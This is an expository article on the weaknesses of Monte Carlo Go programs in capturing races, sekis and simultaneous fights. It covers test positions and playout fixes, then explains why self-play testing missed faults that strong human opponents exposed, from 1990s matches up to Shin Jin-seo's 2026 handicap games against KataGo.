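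The program also has to solve the same race many times. Suppose the search has shown that Black loses a race in the corner. A move on the other side of the board then looks best for Black, because the program hasn't yet solved the race after that move and Black still wins a fair share of the playouts. Once the program has solved the race there too, another distant move looks better. Baudiš calls this the horizon effect, in which such moves keep pushing the loss beyond the part of the tree that has been searched. Schäfers (2014), in *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search for HPC Systems*, contrasts this with people, who treat the race as a local problem and reuse the answer in other lines of play.

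Rapid action value estimation (RAVE), a popular shortcut, made Pachi's difficulty worse. RAVE rates a move by the results of all the playouts in which the same player made it at any later time. This quickly gives the program statistics on every move, but it ignores the order of moves, which can decide a race. Baudiš notes that if the playouts are also biased against the right move, the search may never try it.

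### Approach moves and two-liberty rules

MoGo's programmers started with approach moves. They added a rule for when a playout was about to make a self-atari, which replaced that move with a connection to another group where possible. In the example from the first section, Black would then play the preparatory move at C1 instead of the mistake at D1.

With the rule, MoGo correctly saw that Black could win a test position by moving first. Chaslot and colleagues also played MoGo with the rule against the version without it. The new version won 52.7% (± 0.3) of games on the 9×9 board with 20,000 simulations a move, and 54.7% (± 2.3) on 19×19 with 50,000. The gain is real but small, and MoGo still could not solve more complicated races, even some that Rimmel and colleagues describe as simple.

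Other rules made playouts respond to danger before a chain was in atari. Rimmel and colleagues describe a pair of rules for chains with two liberties:

- **Kill:** if filling one of the two liberties leaves the chain with no way to gain more, fill it.
- **Escape:** if the opponent threatens such a move, play a move that prevents it.

MoGo, Fuego and Many Faces of Go all had rules of this kind. Cazenave reports in *Playing the Right Atari* that a page of code for two-liberty chains raised a program's win rate against GNU Go 3.6, which uses hand-written knowledge, from 50% to 76%. That is a far larger gain than MoGo got from approach moves, but the opponents were different. Two-liberty chains also occur in all kinds of fights, so not all of the gain comes from races.

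The illustration gives a rough idea of how much such rules help in a race. Suppose both sides play randomly until one is down to two liberties, and correctly from then on. The side that needs three moves while its opponent needs four now wins 75% of the time, up from 66%. This is still far from 100% because the rules only take effect near the end of the race.

Valkyria's playouts included fixed answers for the simplest races. Its programmer told Darren, another member of the computer Go mailing list, that a program could almost always get these right, but that they became trickier if the opponent first extended the stones in atari.

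In November 2010, when several programs already had two-liberty rules, David Fotland, the programmer of Many Faces of Go, wrote that strong programs were certainly weaker at semeai than people of the same rating. He concluded that the programs must be stronger than those people in other areas, and hoped Many Faces would become much stronger once it played semeai properly. In the same discussion, Terry McIntyre pointed out that many standard corner sequences leave a race that one side wins by a single move, while the loser gets influence over the rest of the board. If a program misplays a race it has won, its opponent wins the race and keeps the influence.

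Fotland's view was a programmer's judgement rather than a measurement, and races are easily blamed for too much. Dave (2010), in *ManyFaces swindled of victory*, answered Fotland with an account of a game against Fuego. Dave, a 4 dan, was close to resigning when Fuego played an irrelevant move and then lost the game through a series of weak ones. Dave didn't think races were the cause.

### Criticality

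Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, looked for a way to find important fights from the playouts themselves. Coulom (2009), in *Criticality*, proposed a measure of how closely owning a point at the end of a playout goes together with winning it. Rimmel and colleagues give the formula as

criticality(m) = v(m)/N − ( w(m)·W + b(m)·B ) / N²

N is the number of playouts, and v(m) is the number in which the owner of point m wins. White owns the point in w(m) playouts and wins W in total. b(m) and B are the corresponding counts for Black. The first term is how often the point's owner wins, and the second is how often the owner would win if owning the point had nothing to do with winning.

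For example, suppose each side wins 50 of 100 playouts. If whoever captures a certain group always wins the game, the points under that group have v(m) = 100, and their criticality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A point that Black owns in all 100 playouts has v(m) = 50, and its criticality is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Criticality identifies capturing races well because the winner of a race varies from one playout to another. But it doesn't show who should win. In one of Coulom's examples, the playouts gave a corner to Black although White had won the race there. The points around it had high criticality, which can direct the search there but can't correct the playouts.

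Its value depended heavily on how programs used it. Coulom added it to the features Crazy Stone used to rate moves. According to Baudiš, Coulom reported a modest gain in self-play but only a minor one against GNU Go. Rimmel and colleagues report no success in Zen, another leading program, and very little improvement in MoGo, perhaps because other statistics already supplied the same information.

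Baudiš got better results from the criticality measure by adding it to Pachi's RAVE statistics. A move on a critical point received extra imaginary wins, which counted for less as the search collected real results for the move. Pachi used the measure only at positions that the search had visited at least 250 times, because the numbers were unreliable before that. With 500 seconds a game on 19×19, Pachi's win rate against GNU Go rose from 57.6% (± 2.1) to 66.9% (± 2.2). These results are for whole games, so they don't show how many capturing races Pachi judged correctly.

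### Liberty maps

Baudiš also tried to make the playouts learn during the search. Pachi's playouts had rules that suggested moves for chains with two to four liberties, and usually picked one of the suggestions at random. A liberty map records which suggestions work. It identifies a chain by the position of its liberties and the stones next to them, and stores a score for each move the playouts have tried there. The score is high if the player who made the move owns that stone and the points around it at the end of the playout.

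When a later playout reaches a chain with the same liberties, the program usually picks a move that has averaged at least 0.7 out of 1, or one it hasn't tried yet. One time in ten it picks at random. All branches of the tree share the map, so what the program learns about a fight in one branch also helps in the others. Ordinary tree search can't share what it learns between branches this way.

With 6,000 playouts a move, the map raised Pachi's win rate against GNU Go from 45.3% to 50.3%, and Pachi won 55.1% of its games against the version without the map. But maintaining the map takes time. With 500 seconds a game, Pachi's win rate against GNU Go rose from 56.4% to 59.8%, a difference that Baudiš considers borderline, and it won only 50.7% against the version without the map.

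The map is also flawed in principle, because a move can get a high score from the opponent's bad replies in the playouts. The program then learns to rely on mistakes that a real opponent wouldn't make.

### Finding races in the scores

Monte Carlo programs usually record who won each playout and discard the margin. Graf and colleagues used the margin. If a large group lives in some playouts and dies in others, the final scores form two clusters with a gap between them, and the average score can fall in that gap, where it matches neither result.

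The method first smooths the distribution of scores and treats each sufficiently high peak as a cluster. Then, for each point on the board, it measures how strongly a player's ownership of that point correlates with a score in a given cluster. This is a version of criticality, which normally correlates ownership only with winning. The points with high values show where the race is.

They tested the method in their program Gomorra on five positions that Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller had designed to expose weaknesses in Monte Carlo programs. Each position contains two capturing races, and White wins the game with correct play. In the position they describe most fully, 128,000 playouts produced four clusters, one for each combination of results in the two races. The method located both races in all five positions, and the clusters included the correct result, but Gomorra's own evaluation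 wrongly favoured Black every time.

They also analysed a 13×13 game that Pachi lost to Alex Ketelaars, an amateur 1 dan, at the 2012 European Go Congress. The scores again had several peaks, and Gomorra had trouble recognising that the lower left belonged to White.

Graf and colleagues had not yet connected the method to Gomorra's search, so there are no playing results for it. It can find a race only if the possible results lead to clearly different scores, and they acknowledge that a cluster may have some other cause. The hardest step also remains, which is to work out which playouts are right when they disagree about a group. They were convinced that large gains would come only from using the information inside the playouts. Two of them later worked on playouts that adapt during the search, in *Adaptive Playouts in Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Graf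 and Platzner, 2015).

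## Why did two simultaneous fights, or a seki, mislead Monte Carlo programs?

In July 2010 an experimental version of Fuego played Ping-Chiang Chou, a 4-dan professional, on the 9×9 board in Barcelona. Fuego played Black and ran on 56 processor cores. In a common opening on this board, Black builds a wall through the middle and White makes a group on each side. With a komi of 7.5, Black needs 45 of the 81 points, which is very hard if both white groups live. Chou had two such groups and considered the game decided at move 12. Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at near 50% for the next thirty moves.

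Martin Müller, one of Fuego's developers, had to resign on the program's behalf. In *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* (Müller, 2010), he blames two old faults. One of the white groups often died in the playouts, and Fuego did not clearly recognize that White was alive in a seki after Black attacked. Its estimate even rose after White had lived in the seki.

Fuego lost its other game as Black, against the 9-dan Chun-Hsun Chou, in much the same way. Both white groups were alive after move 10, but Fuego's estimate stayed fairly close to even until move 35. But as White, it beat Ping-Chiang Chou by half a point. Müller (2011) explains in *Challenges in Monte Carlo Tree Search* that only one part of the board mattered at a time in this game, which a single search of the whole board handles well.

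### Why two fights are worse than one

In a later controlled study, *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller (2013) call a group "safe" if it lives with reasonable play but may easily die in a playout. A "solid" group has eyes so definite that it rarely dies even in a playout. Chou's groups were safe, and a low-dan amateur should have had no trouble winning with them, but they were not solid.

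Suppose the playouts resolve each fight correctly 60% of the time. With one safe group and one solid group, White wins 60% of the playouts, and the program correctly favours White. With two safe groups, White must survive both fights, which happens in 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of the playouts. Black wins the other 64%, so the program wrongly favours Black.

This assumes that the two results are independent and that Black wins if either group dies. Every error then helps Black, so the errors cannot cancel, and White wins fewer playouts as the number of fights grows. If White had to survive five fights and the playouts got each one right 90% of the time, White would win only 59% of the playouts.

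The search tree could correct this by playing the fights out, but searching two fights together is much harder than searching them one at a time. Suppose Black can attack each white group with three moves in a fixed order, and White has to answer each one locally. Each fight alone is a single line of six moves. Together they take twelve moves, and Black can interleave the attacks in 20 orders. A person reads each fight separately and combines the results. Couëtoux and colleagues note that such divide-and-conquer methods had worked for endgame puzzles and small isolated life-and-death problems, but not yet inside a full-board Monte Carlo program.

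Another game from Barcelona shows the errors inside the playouts. On a 13×13 board, Fuego had Black and two handicap stones against the amateur 6 dan Shang-Rong Tsai. After move 117 White led by about 26 points to 18, but Fuego still gave itself a 60% chance of winning after more than three million playouts. Müller later counted who owned each point at the end of the playouts. White had won a capturing race in the top left, but owned those points in only about 60% of the playouts. In the bottom left, Black captured some completely safe white stones in more than half of the playouts. Increasing the number of playouts from 10,000 to 10 million seemed to improve the ownership estimates in the top left but not in the bottom left.

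Müller also followed one playout move by move. In the bottom left, an early capture accidentally put the safe white stones at risk. White could have saved them with one move, but none of Fuego's playout rules generated it, so Fuego could only have chosen it at random. In the top left, a random white move destroyed half an eye. Another provoked a reply that captured some white stones, a third filled more of White's own eye space, and the whole group died. Several similar fights in the playout ended correctly, but Black won because of these two.

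### The two-group test

Huang and Müller built 15 positions on the 9×9 board in which White has two safe groups and is winning, with Black to play. Each position has two controls, which differ from it only by a few extra stones that make one of the groups solid. If a program does well on the controls but badly on the original, the combination of fights is the likely cause.

They used three pass marks. Since Black is losing, a correct estimate of Black's chances is close to 0, and a program passed if its estimate was no higher than 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. The arithmetic above gives a rough idea of how demanding these marks are. If the estimate comes from the playouts alone, they have to get each fight right at least this often:

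| Highest estimate that passes | One fight | Two fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 84% |

Ten programs took part in the study. Nine were Monte Carlo programs, which used between 1,000 and 128,000 playouts a move. Only seven programs could output their estimates for this test. Most of the seven failed more than half of the two-group positions even at a threshold of 0.5, which means they made Black the favourite in positions Black had lost. At a threshold of 0.3, Fuego passed none, even with 128,000 playouts, and Gomorra passed one.

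Huang and Müller found the largest gaps between the two-group positions and the controls in Fuego, Gomorra, Pachi, Many Faces of Go and Steenvreter. Steenvreter solved most of the controls and did well on the two-group positions at the 0.5 mark. Aya's gap was smaller, but only because it also did rather badly on the controls. Zen was far ahead of the rest and solved most of the two-group positions.

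Fuego scored zero partly because Huang and Müller adjusted the difficulty so that its search tree could mostly settle one safe group but not two. The other programs' results are better evidence that the problem was general. The limit of 128,000 playouts is also low for a match, but the games in Barcelona suggest that millions of playouts would not have been enough for Fuego.

The comparison between programs is less fair than it looks. When Shih-Chieh (Aja) Huang announced the test in 2012, he asked programmers to run their own programs and send in the results. Everyone used the same numbers of playouts but different computers. Zen's developers described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge, so 128,000 of them would have taken longer than the same number of simpler ones. The test measures how much useful information a program gets from each playout, but shows little about how well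 it performs in a given time.

### Search-bound and simulation-bound positions

Huang and Müller also designed the study to separate two causes of failure. They call a position search-bound if a stronger search can solve it but better playouts alone cannot. An example might be a hard tactical problem whose answer is a very unusual move, such as filling one's own eye. A position is simulation-bound if better playouts can solve it but search alone cannot. They also allow for positions in which neither helps, and name those with several simultaneous fights as the main candidates.

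Zen's results count against putting the two-group positions in this last class, because good playouts seem to be enough, at least on a small board. But Zen's techniques are unpublished, so nobody outside its team could check which part of the program was responsible for the results.

Zen was good at these positions, but it still lost six straight 9×9 games to three professionals in November 2012. *Computer Go Research* (Müller, 2015) attributes the losses to the professionals' ability to search critical lines more deeply than Zen could.

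### How a playout breaks a seki

In the seki from the first section, neither player should play on the two shared liberties, D1 and D2, but random playouts do. In MoGo's scheme, for example, a side passes only when it has no legal move, so one side eventually plays D1 or D2 and the other captures its chain. If both sides are equally likely to make this mistake, each chain dies in half of the playouts. The correct result, in which both chains live, almost never occurs.

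More search helps less with a seki than with an ordinary fight. A program can settle a life-and-death question by playing it out in the tree, but a seki has no moves to play out. It survives only if both sides leave it alone for the rest of the game, so unless the tree reaches nearly to the end, each playout may still break it.

Forbidding self-atari in the playouts would stop either player from wrongly playing it in a seki. However, the same rule made dead groups look alive in the nakade example, because the attacker there has to play a self-atari.

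Forbidding self-atari only for large chains can be worse than having no rule. In 2015, Igor Polyakov was writing a Go program that allowed self-atari for small chains, because these can form a nakade, and forbade it for large ones. In one position, a small black chain and a large white one were in seki. Black could play the suicidal move in most playouts but White never could, so the program judged that White was winning. Without the rule, both sides would at least have made such mistakes.

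Some programmers wrote code for particular kinds of seki. Magnus Persson, the programmer of Valkyria, replied to Polyakov that he would try to detect the cleanest basic types perfectly and add special cases for the rest. But it is hard to cover every case. Pebbles had a rule against one bad exchange in a seki, but according to its programmer it still rated the position as hugely favourable to one side, because the other side played a different losing move in the playouts.

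Adding knowledge of seki can also weaken a program's play elsewhere. Müller had long ago written a fix that greatly improved Fuego's play in seki, but he left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall, so Fuego played without it in Barcelona. Work on the problem has continued, and *Pachi 12 for Windows* (lemonsqueez, 2026) lists seki fixes among the changes in a new version of Pachi.

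### The seki test

For their second test, Huang and Müller made 33 positions on the 9×9 board, each with White to play and at least one seki that is already on the board or could arise. White can win every position, sometimes by passing. This time they scored the program's move instead of its estimate, and counted it as correct only if it was on their list.

| Program | Best result out of 33 |
|---|---|
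| Zen | 33 |
| Steenvreter | 33 |
| Many Faces of Go | 32 |
| Aya | 32 |
| Crazy Stone | 30 |
| GNU Go | 29 |
| Fuego | about half |

Fuego had no knowledge of seki in its playouts. GNU Go, the only program in the study that did not use Monte Carlo search, relied on hand-written knowledge and solved far more of the positions than Fuego. More playouts generally helped only a little, except in Aya, which went from 27 correct answers with 1,000 playouts to 32 with 128,000.

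Huang and Müller conclude that knowledge of seki in the playouts is crucial. The results fit this conclusion, but the programs differed in many other ways, and nobody tested the same program with and without this knowledge. Aya's improvement also suggests that search can make up for some of the missing knowledge, at least on a small board where the end of the game is near.

Scoring exact moves can also mislead, because a program can find the right move for the wrong reason. When Coulom (2012) first ran Crazy Stone on an early version of the test, he thought many of its correct answers were "probably a bit lucky", because its evaluation was rarely correct. He then discovered that the program had been using the wrong komi. With the right one, it made only three errors at the slowest settings, and he wasn't sure all three were errors. In one remaining position, which he called a very funny kind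 of seki, Crazy Stone played correctly but still evaluated White's position as bad.

A program can pass the seki test by finding an acceptable move without evaluating the position correctly. The two-group test reveals a wrong estimate, but Black loses whatever it plays, so the test can't show whether the error would lose a game. The error probably did lose a game earlier, in the opening, when Fuego chose a line that gave White two groups because it estimated that it could kill one of them.

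### Changing only the playouts

Tobias Graf and Marco Platzner provided the missing comparison within one program. Their program, Abakus, chose playout moves with weighted patterns, much like AlphaGo's playout policy. The usual weights came from expert games and stayed fixed during the search. Graf and Platzner added a second set of weights, tied to particular points on the board, which started at zero and changed after each playout:

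w ← w + α × [ (r − b) × g − λ × w ]

Here r is 1 if the playout was a win and 0 if it was a loss, and b is the search's win rate so far. The term g is the change in the weights that would make that playout's moves more likely. The constant α sets the size of each step, and λ pulls the new weights back towards zero so the playouts don't drift too far from ordinary Go.

For example, suppose White has been winning 40% of the playouts. If White wins the next one, White's moves in it become more likely, with a factor of 0.6. If White loses, they become less likely, with a factor of 0.4. Black's moves change in the same way according to Black's results. Over thousands of playouts, White can learn the replies that keep a particular group alive.

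On the two-group positions, Abakus with fixed playouts had trouble lowering its estimate of Black's chances below 30% whenever its first estimate was badly wrong. With adaptive playouts, it started with the same errors in several positions but moved steadily towards the right answer. In others it improved only slowly, because its patterns could not describe the moves that one of the groups needed. Both versions used the same search method, so this is stronger evidence than Zen's score that the playouts were the main obstacle.

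The adaptive version also played better in whole games on the full board. With four seconds a move for each program, Abakus's win rate against Pachi rose from 48.7% to 68.8% (± 2.8), even though the extra calculations slowed it by about a third on 16 processor threads. These games don't show how much of the gain came from positions with several fights.

The experiment also exposed a mistake in the test. In the second of the 15 positions, Abakus's estimate of Black's chances fell as expected until about 131,000 playouts, just past the limit of the original study, and then rose to more than 80%. Once the playouts had learned to keep both white groups alive under ordinary attacks, the search found a working attack at J4, which kills the lower group by winning a ko. Huang confirmed that the position is a win for Black, so any program that had passed it in the original test had given the wrong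 answer.

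## Why did strong human opponents reveal what self-play did not?

Human opponents exposed many of these faults. Fuego lost games to professionals in Barcelona because of its trouble with two groups. Chaslot and colleagues wrote in 2009 that MoGo's nakade weakness had almost never appeared before humans found it, because they developed MoGo mainly by self-play and most other Monte Carlo programs had the same weakness. They cite a post by David Fotland on the computer Go mailing list, "UCT and solving life and death" (UCT is tree search with the UCB score). They did not count games, so the claim rests on the observations of people who watched these programs closely.

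### Two copies of one mistake

To test a change by self-play, a programmer plays the new version against the old one many times and keeps the change if the new version wins clearly more than half the games. This method is poor at revealing faults that both versions share.

Black should defend the group with three empty points in a row, A1, B1 and C1, by playing at B1, but the playouts make the group look fairly safe, so Black plays elsewhere. White's copy of the program runs the same playouts, so it also gives B1 a low value and plays elsewhere. Both sides have now made a serious mistake, and neither has been punished. Late in the game, when few other moves are left, one of them may play B1, but it is as likely to be Black as White. Over many games each copy gains from the fault as often as it loses from it, so the score stays at 50%.

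The program's own estimates don't help the programmer either, because they contain the same error. Someone has to look at the position and notice that the group could have died.

Weak human opponents seldom reveal these misjudgments. Jacques, a contributor to the same mailing-list discussion as Darren, remarked that a play at the key point of a bulky five may look like genius to a complete novice but is obvious to anyone who has learned a little. A novice who can't find that move won't punish a program for allowing it, and will probably lose for many other reasons anyway.

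Strong players both see the move and look for the chance to play it. In the thread that Dave joined in 2010, Terry McIntyre wrote that they recognise dead shapes at a glance and seek positions simple enough to judge with certainty. He also recalled that it used to be fairly easy to set up a ladder together with a stone that broke it, and that programs would play the ladder out as if the stone weren't there.

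MoGo made a similar mistake in September 2008, according to computer-go.info, a website that lists games between people and programs. It was running on a 200-node supercomputer and had seven handicap stones against the professional Myungwan Kim. From move 39 to move 73 it chased one of Kim's chains in a ladder that could not work because the chain had an extra liberty. Kim won easily.

### How many test games it takes

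Some arithmetic shows how much difference a deliberate opponent makes. Suppose two programs are equally strong except that one has a fault. If the fault arises in a fraction f of their games and turns a fraction c of those games from wins into losses, the faulty program's win rate falls from 50% to 50% minus f × c.

A test has to tell this drop apart from luck. Over n games between equal programs, chance alone moves the win rate by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. If the programmer wants a drop of two standard errors, the number of games needed is about

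n = 1 / (f × c)²

Now suppose that the fault arises in 2% of games and turns each of them from an even game into a certain loss. It then costs half of the games in which it arises, or 1% of all games, and the test needs about 10,000 games. If an opponent can bring the fault about in half of the games, it costs 25% of them, and about 16 games are enough. (These are minimum figures, since a test of this size would still miss the fault about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the numbers are roughly 20,000 and 32.)

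Even the larger test works only if the opponent doesn't have the fault. When both sides share it, the expected drop is zero and no number of games will reveal it. A programmer who wants a version without the fault usually has to write one, which requires already knowing what is wrong. Ten thousand games can therefore confirm a repair but are a poor way to discover that one is needed. A strong human who can read the position may identify the mistake from a single game.

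MoGo's own figures cast doubt on the claim that the weakness almost never appeared. The repaired version won 66.2% of its longest games against the old one, 16.2 points more than an even score. By the formula, about 38 such games would have been enough to detect the difference. Between otherwise equal programs, a fault can turn at most half of the games it affects from wins into losses, so this one must have affected at least 32% of the games.

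The repair probably changed which positions came up. A program whose playouts evaluate a dying group correctly favours moves that lead to the kill, so the repaired MoGo steered games towards positions its predecessor misjudged, much as a strong human would, although it had no information about its opponent. In games between two old copies, neither program's playouts favoured those moves. The result supports the explanation but also shows that the opponent need not be human.

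### Faults that other programs found

Programs had exposed such errors before. Valkyria won games from lost positions because its rivals were weak at life and death. *Twenty-third KGS Computer Go Tournament*, a report on one of the regular contests for programs on the KGS Go server, describes a similar case. GNU Go had explicit code for eyes and detected that its group needed two, but it did not predict the effect of a Black move at K3. MoGo played there and killed the group.

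The report's writer, a 2 kyu, misread parts of this fight in an earlier version and needed another person's analysis to correct it. The opposing program exploited the program's error during the game, but identifying that error took someone good at reading Go positions.

MoGo and GNU Go were very different programs, but most of the strong programs of 2009 used the same search and similar playouts. Contests between those programs were therefore in part self-play, and the Monte Carlo programs could share a weakness for years without it hurting their tournament results.

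### Was the fault worth repairing?

Magnus Persson defended his rivals' neglect of nakade partly by pointing to the effort it required. He thought the programmers of strong programs looked for improvements that took fewer than ten lines of code and didn't slow the program down. Nakade took more work than that, so they worked on things such as urgent shapes instead, and their programs became much stronger. He wrote that complaints about nakade from human opponents just meant the programmer had made the right choices for the effort available.

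Persson supposed that a program loses 75% of the one in ten games in which the fight over eye space isn't settled early. If a repair raised its win rate in those games to 50%, its overall win rate would rise by 2.5 percentage points. A programmer would need about 1,600 games to detect a gain of that size, and many other improvements were larger and easier to make.

Against an opponent who can force such a game every time, the same repair would gain 25 points. Persson's priorities were sensible for a program that mostly played other programs, or people who took no interest in its weaknesses. A programmer who tests by self-play can't tell whether a shared fault belongs at the bottom of the list, because the test doesn't measure how much the fault hurts the program's results.

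In the 2010 thread, Fotland hoped Many Faces would become much stronger once it played capturing races properly. The size of any gain depended on how often races decided games, however, and Persson had found that adding one piece of knowledge could weaken a program unless the programmer added another at the same time.

Fotland and Persson were not answering each other directly, and they could both be right. Fotland compared programs with people, who can aim for a weakness, while Persson considered overall strength for a given amount of work. By then programmers had evidently made some of the easier repairs. McIntyre reported that strong programs usually no longer fell into simple nakade or ladder traps, although they still failed in capturing races.

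### Opponents who knew the program

People had exploited programs long before Monte Carlo search. In August 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 6 dan who also wrote Go programs, gave Many Faces 29 handicap stones and won by six points. A few months later the same program won the Ing Cup. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes how he won. He first scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses, but Many Faces defended well. In the lower left he used a confused ko fight to secure one group, and by move 85 he had reduced a black group there to a single eye. Many Faces then played too many moves trying to save it, and failed. Later, Müller cut off a second group in the lower right. Its two eye spaces seemed safe, but each depended on the other, and he used this to kill the group. He then caught up in the endgame.

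Most of the program's moves were reasonable. Müller thought its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on even terms when it could have played slow, very safe moves and given up only part of its lead. He contrasted the game with the final of the 1999 Ing Cup, in which the programs Go4++ and Goemate mostly surrounded territory and hardly fought. He considered this style typical of tournaments between programs at the time and wrote that it hid much of Go's complexity. If neither program starts a difficult fight, the result can't show which of them would misread one.

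Müller knew how Go programs worked and where they were likely to go wrong, which probably helped him win while giving 29 stones. His strength alone doesn't explain the result. According to computer-go.info, a Korean trainee professional gave a later version of Many Faces only 15 stones in 2001 and lost. That version was presumably stronger than the one Müller beat, but hardly by 14 stones.

A much weaker player provides an even better example. In 1997, two of three Taiwanese trainee professionals, roughly amateur 6 dans, lost to HandTalk when they gave it 11 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, beat it giving 17. (The introduction to the list says 20, but the entry for the game says 17.) Gailly gave six more stones despite being ten ranks weaker, so on the usual scale of one stone per rank he did about 16 stones better than the trainees. He played the commercial version, which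 may have been weaker than the one in the contest. But he had also spent many games investigating HandTalk and learning to exploit it, which was the more important difference according to computer-go.info.

An opponent doesn't have to be very strong to expose a program's faults. Gailly could read well enough to recognise the program's errors, and he played often enough to learn how to reproduce them. A stronger player would recognise errors more easily and need fewer games to learn how to trigger them again.

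The website adds that this kind of learning became harder after 2008, because Monte Carlo programs choose their moves partly at random. An opponent could no longer be sure that a program would repeat a blunder in the same position. This randomness protects a program against someone who has memorised a winning game, but less so against someone who knows what kind of position to aim for, because a biased playout rule misjudges all positions of that kind.

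MoGo's games in Taiwan in February 2009 suggest that people could still learn quickly. In five of its matches, each side won at least one game, and in all five the human lost the first game and won the rest. Four ended 1–1 and one ended 3–1 to the human. If the order of wins and losses were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The website suggests that the players learned from their first game or from talking to one another. It doesn't say what they learned, so it may have had nothing to do with nakade or capturing races.

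### The Jeju games of 2009

The games played on Jeju Island in South Korea in August 2009 have better documentation. Four programs played twelve games against two people: Chun-Hsun Chou, the 9-dan professional who also appeared in Barcelona, and Shen-Su Chang, an amateur 6 dan. The humans won eight games and the programs four. Rimmel and colleagues comment on every game the programs lost:

| Program | Game | Winner | What went wrong |
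|---|---|---|---|
| Many Faces | 19×19, seven stones | Chou | Lost all four corners, then Chou invaded the centre |
| MoGo | 19×19, four stones | Chang | Kept trying to kill two stones that it couldn't kill |
| MoGo | 9×9, as White | Chou | Bad position out of its opening book |
| MoGo | 9×9, as Black | Chou | Bad move in its opening book |
| Many Faces | 9×9, as White | Chang | A seki in the upper right saved two black stones |
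| Many Faces | 9×9, as Black | Chang | Lost a capturing race |
| Fuego | 9×9, as Black | Chou | Weak third move, then a race that White won by nakade |
| Zen | 19×19, seven stones | Chou | Left corners undefended and lost a race in one of them |

A capturing race or a seki played a part in four of the eight losses. In the games that Fuego and Zen lost, this was only one of the causes. The other four losses came from opening books, poor protection of the corners and excessive aggression. None of these involved misreading the kinds of local fight described here, except possibly MoGo's attempt to kill the two stones.

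MoGo also lost an extra game to Chou on the full board with a seven-stone handicap. It lost a capturing race in the upper right and did not detect this until Chou's moves had made the result completely clear.

These comments don't show that Chou and Chang deliberately aimed for races. Nor were the programs generally weak in fights. Rimmel and colleagues describe Monte Carlo programs as very strong at killing groups, and Zen won one of its two games against Chang by punishing a mistake at move 29 with a kill. The evidence is that programs lost games to strong humans because of races and sekis often enough for an observer to notice after a dozen games. The self-play results hadn't made this weakness noticeable.

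### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

Humans had much less to exploit by the time Lee Sedol played AlphaGo in March 2016. Lee won only the fourth of their five games, all played without a handicap. He had three losses to learn from by then, which fits the pattern in Taiwan, but he lost the fifth game.

That last loss is weak evidence against a fault that Lee could trigger at will, since he had every reason to try again. It doesn't show whether he had found a real blind spot that he couldn't reach a second time or AlphaGo had simply misread one hard position.

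### Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

Ten years later, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that learns through self-play, is the strongest Go program in general use. Shin received two handicap stones, which gave him an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start.

KataGo didn't play under especially bad conditions. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours for the game. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. But Shin considered 20 seconds enough for it to find its best move every time. He told Seoul Shinmun, in *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), that in practice he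 had never beaten even weaker settings of KataGo with two stones.

In the first game, Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move, an unusual approach to a corner, made a month of preparation useless. Shin thought the move lost about a point. In a later fight along the lower side, he tried to split White's stones with move 103 and fell behind. KataGo then played a vital point on the second line in the lower right corner and captured five black stones. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

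In the second game, Shin steered into a joseki, a standard corner sequence, that lasted more than 50 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* explains that he chose it because it settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game. At move 102 Shin departed from his plan and cut a large white group in two. His estimated chance of winning fell to 89% at one point, but he won the fight and went on to win the game by 4.5 points.

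In the third game, Shin kept to his plan. He told Seoul Shinmun, in *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026), that he chose his first move because KataGo always seemed to continue in much the same way after the alternative. According to the commentator Park Jung-sang, Shin knowingly accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. By about move 80 he had a huge framework from the upper side to the centre, and he won by 11.5 points.

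Comparing these games with the known faults of similar programs can help show whether a blind spot played a part. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about KataGo's training, lists fights over large distances and certain unusual shapes as weaknesses. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports Wu's suggestion that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves. None of the accounts of the match mentions a looped group or an especially unusual shape.

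The fight in the second game is the nearest candidate for a blind spot, because it involved a large group in the centre, but it doesn't fit the usual pattern. When a program has a blind spot, its estimate typically stays high while its position collapses, and then drops suddenly. Here the estimate favoured Shin before, during and after the fight. The margins are also evidence against a collapse. Shin's estimated lead shrank from 18.5 points to 4.5 in the second game and from 18.5 to 11.5 in the third, so KataGo gained about 14 and 7 points on him and lost both games only because it didn't erase his whole lead.

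Shin's difficulties in practice are also evidence that he hadn't found a blind spot. When he tried meeting KataGo head-on while preparing for the match, it sometimes overturned his lead early. Even after the match, he told The Korea Times that he couldn't say with confidence that he would beat it consistently with two stones. A player who knew of a blind spot wouldn't need two stones, and people who have learned the ring attack have beaten programs of this strength without a handicap.

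Shin exploited KataGo's style of play. He said he had used its habit of playing only its top-rated moves, and described its weakness as being "too perfect", because it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. The stronger side in a handicap game usually needs complications, and Müller created them from the start when he gave the stones in 1998. KataGo chooses the move with the best expected result against good play, which is often not the move most likely to confuse a human who is ahead. The odd approach in the first game was an exception, or at least had the effect of one, and Shin lost that game.

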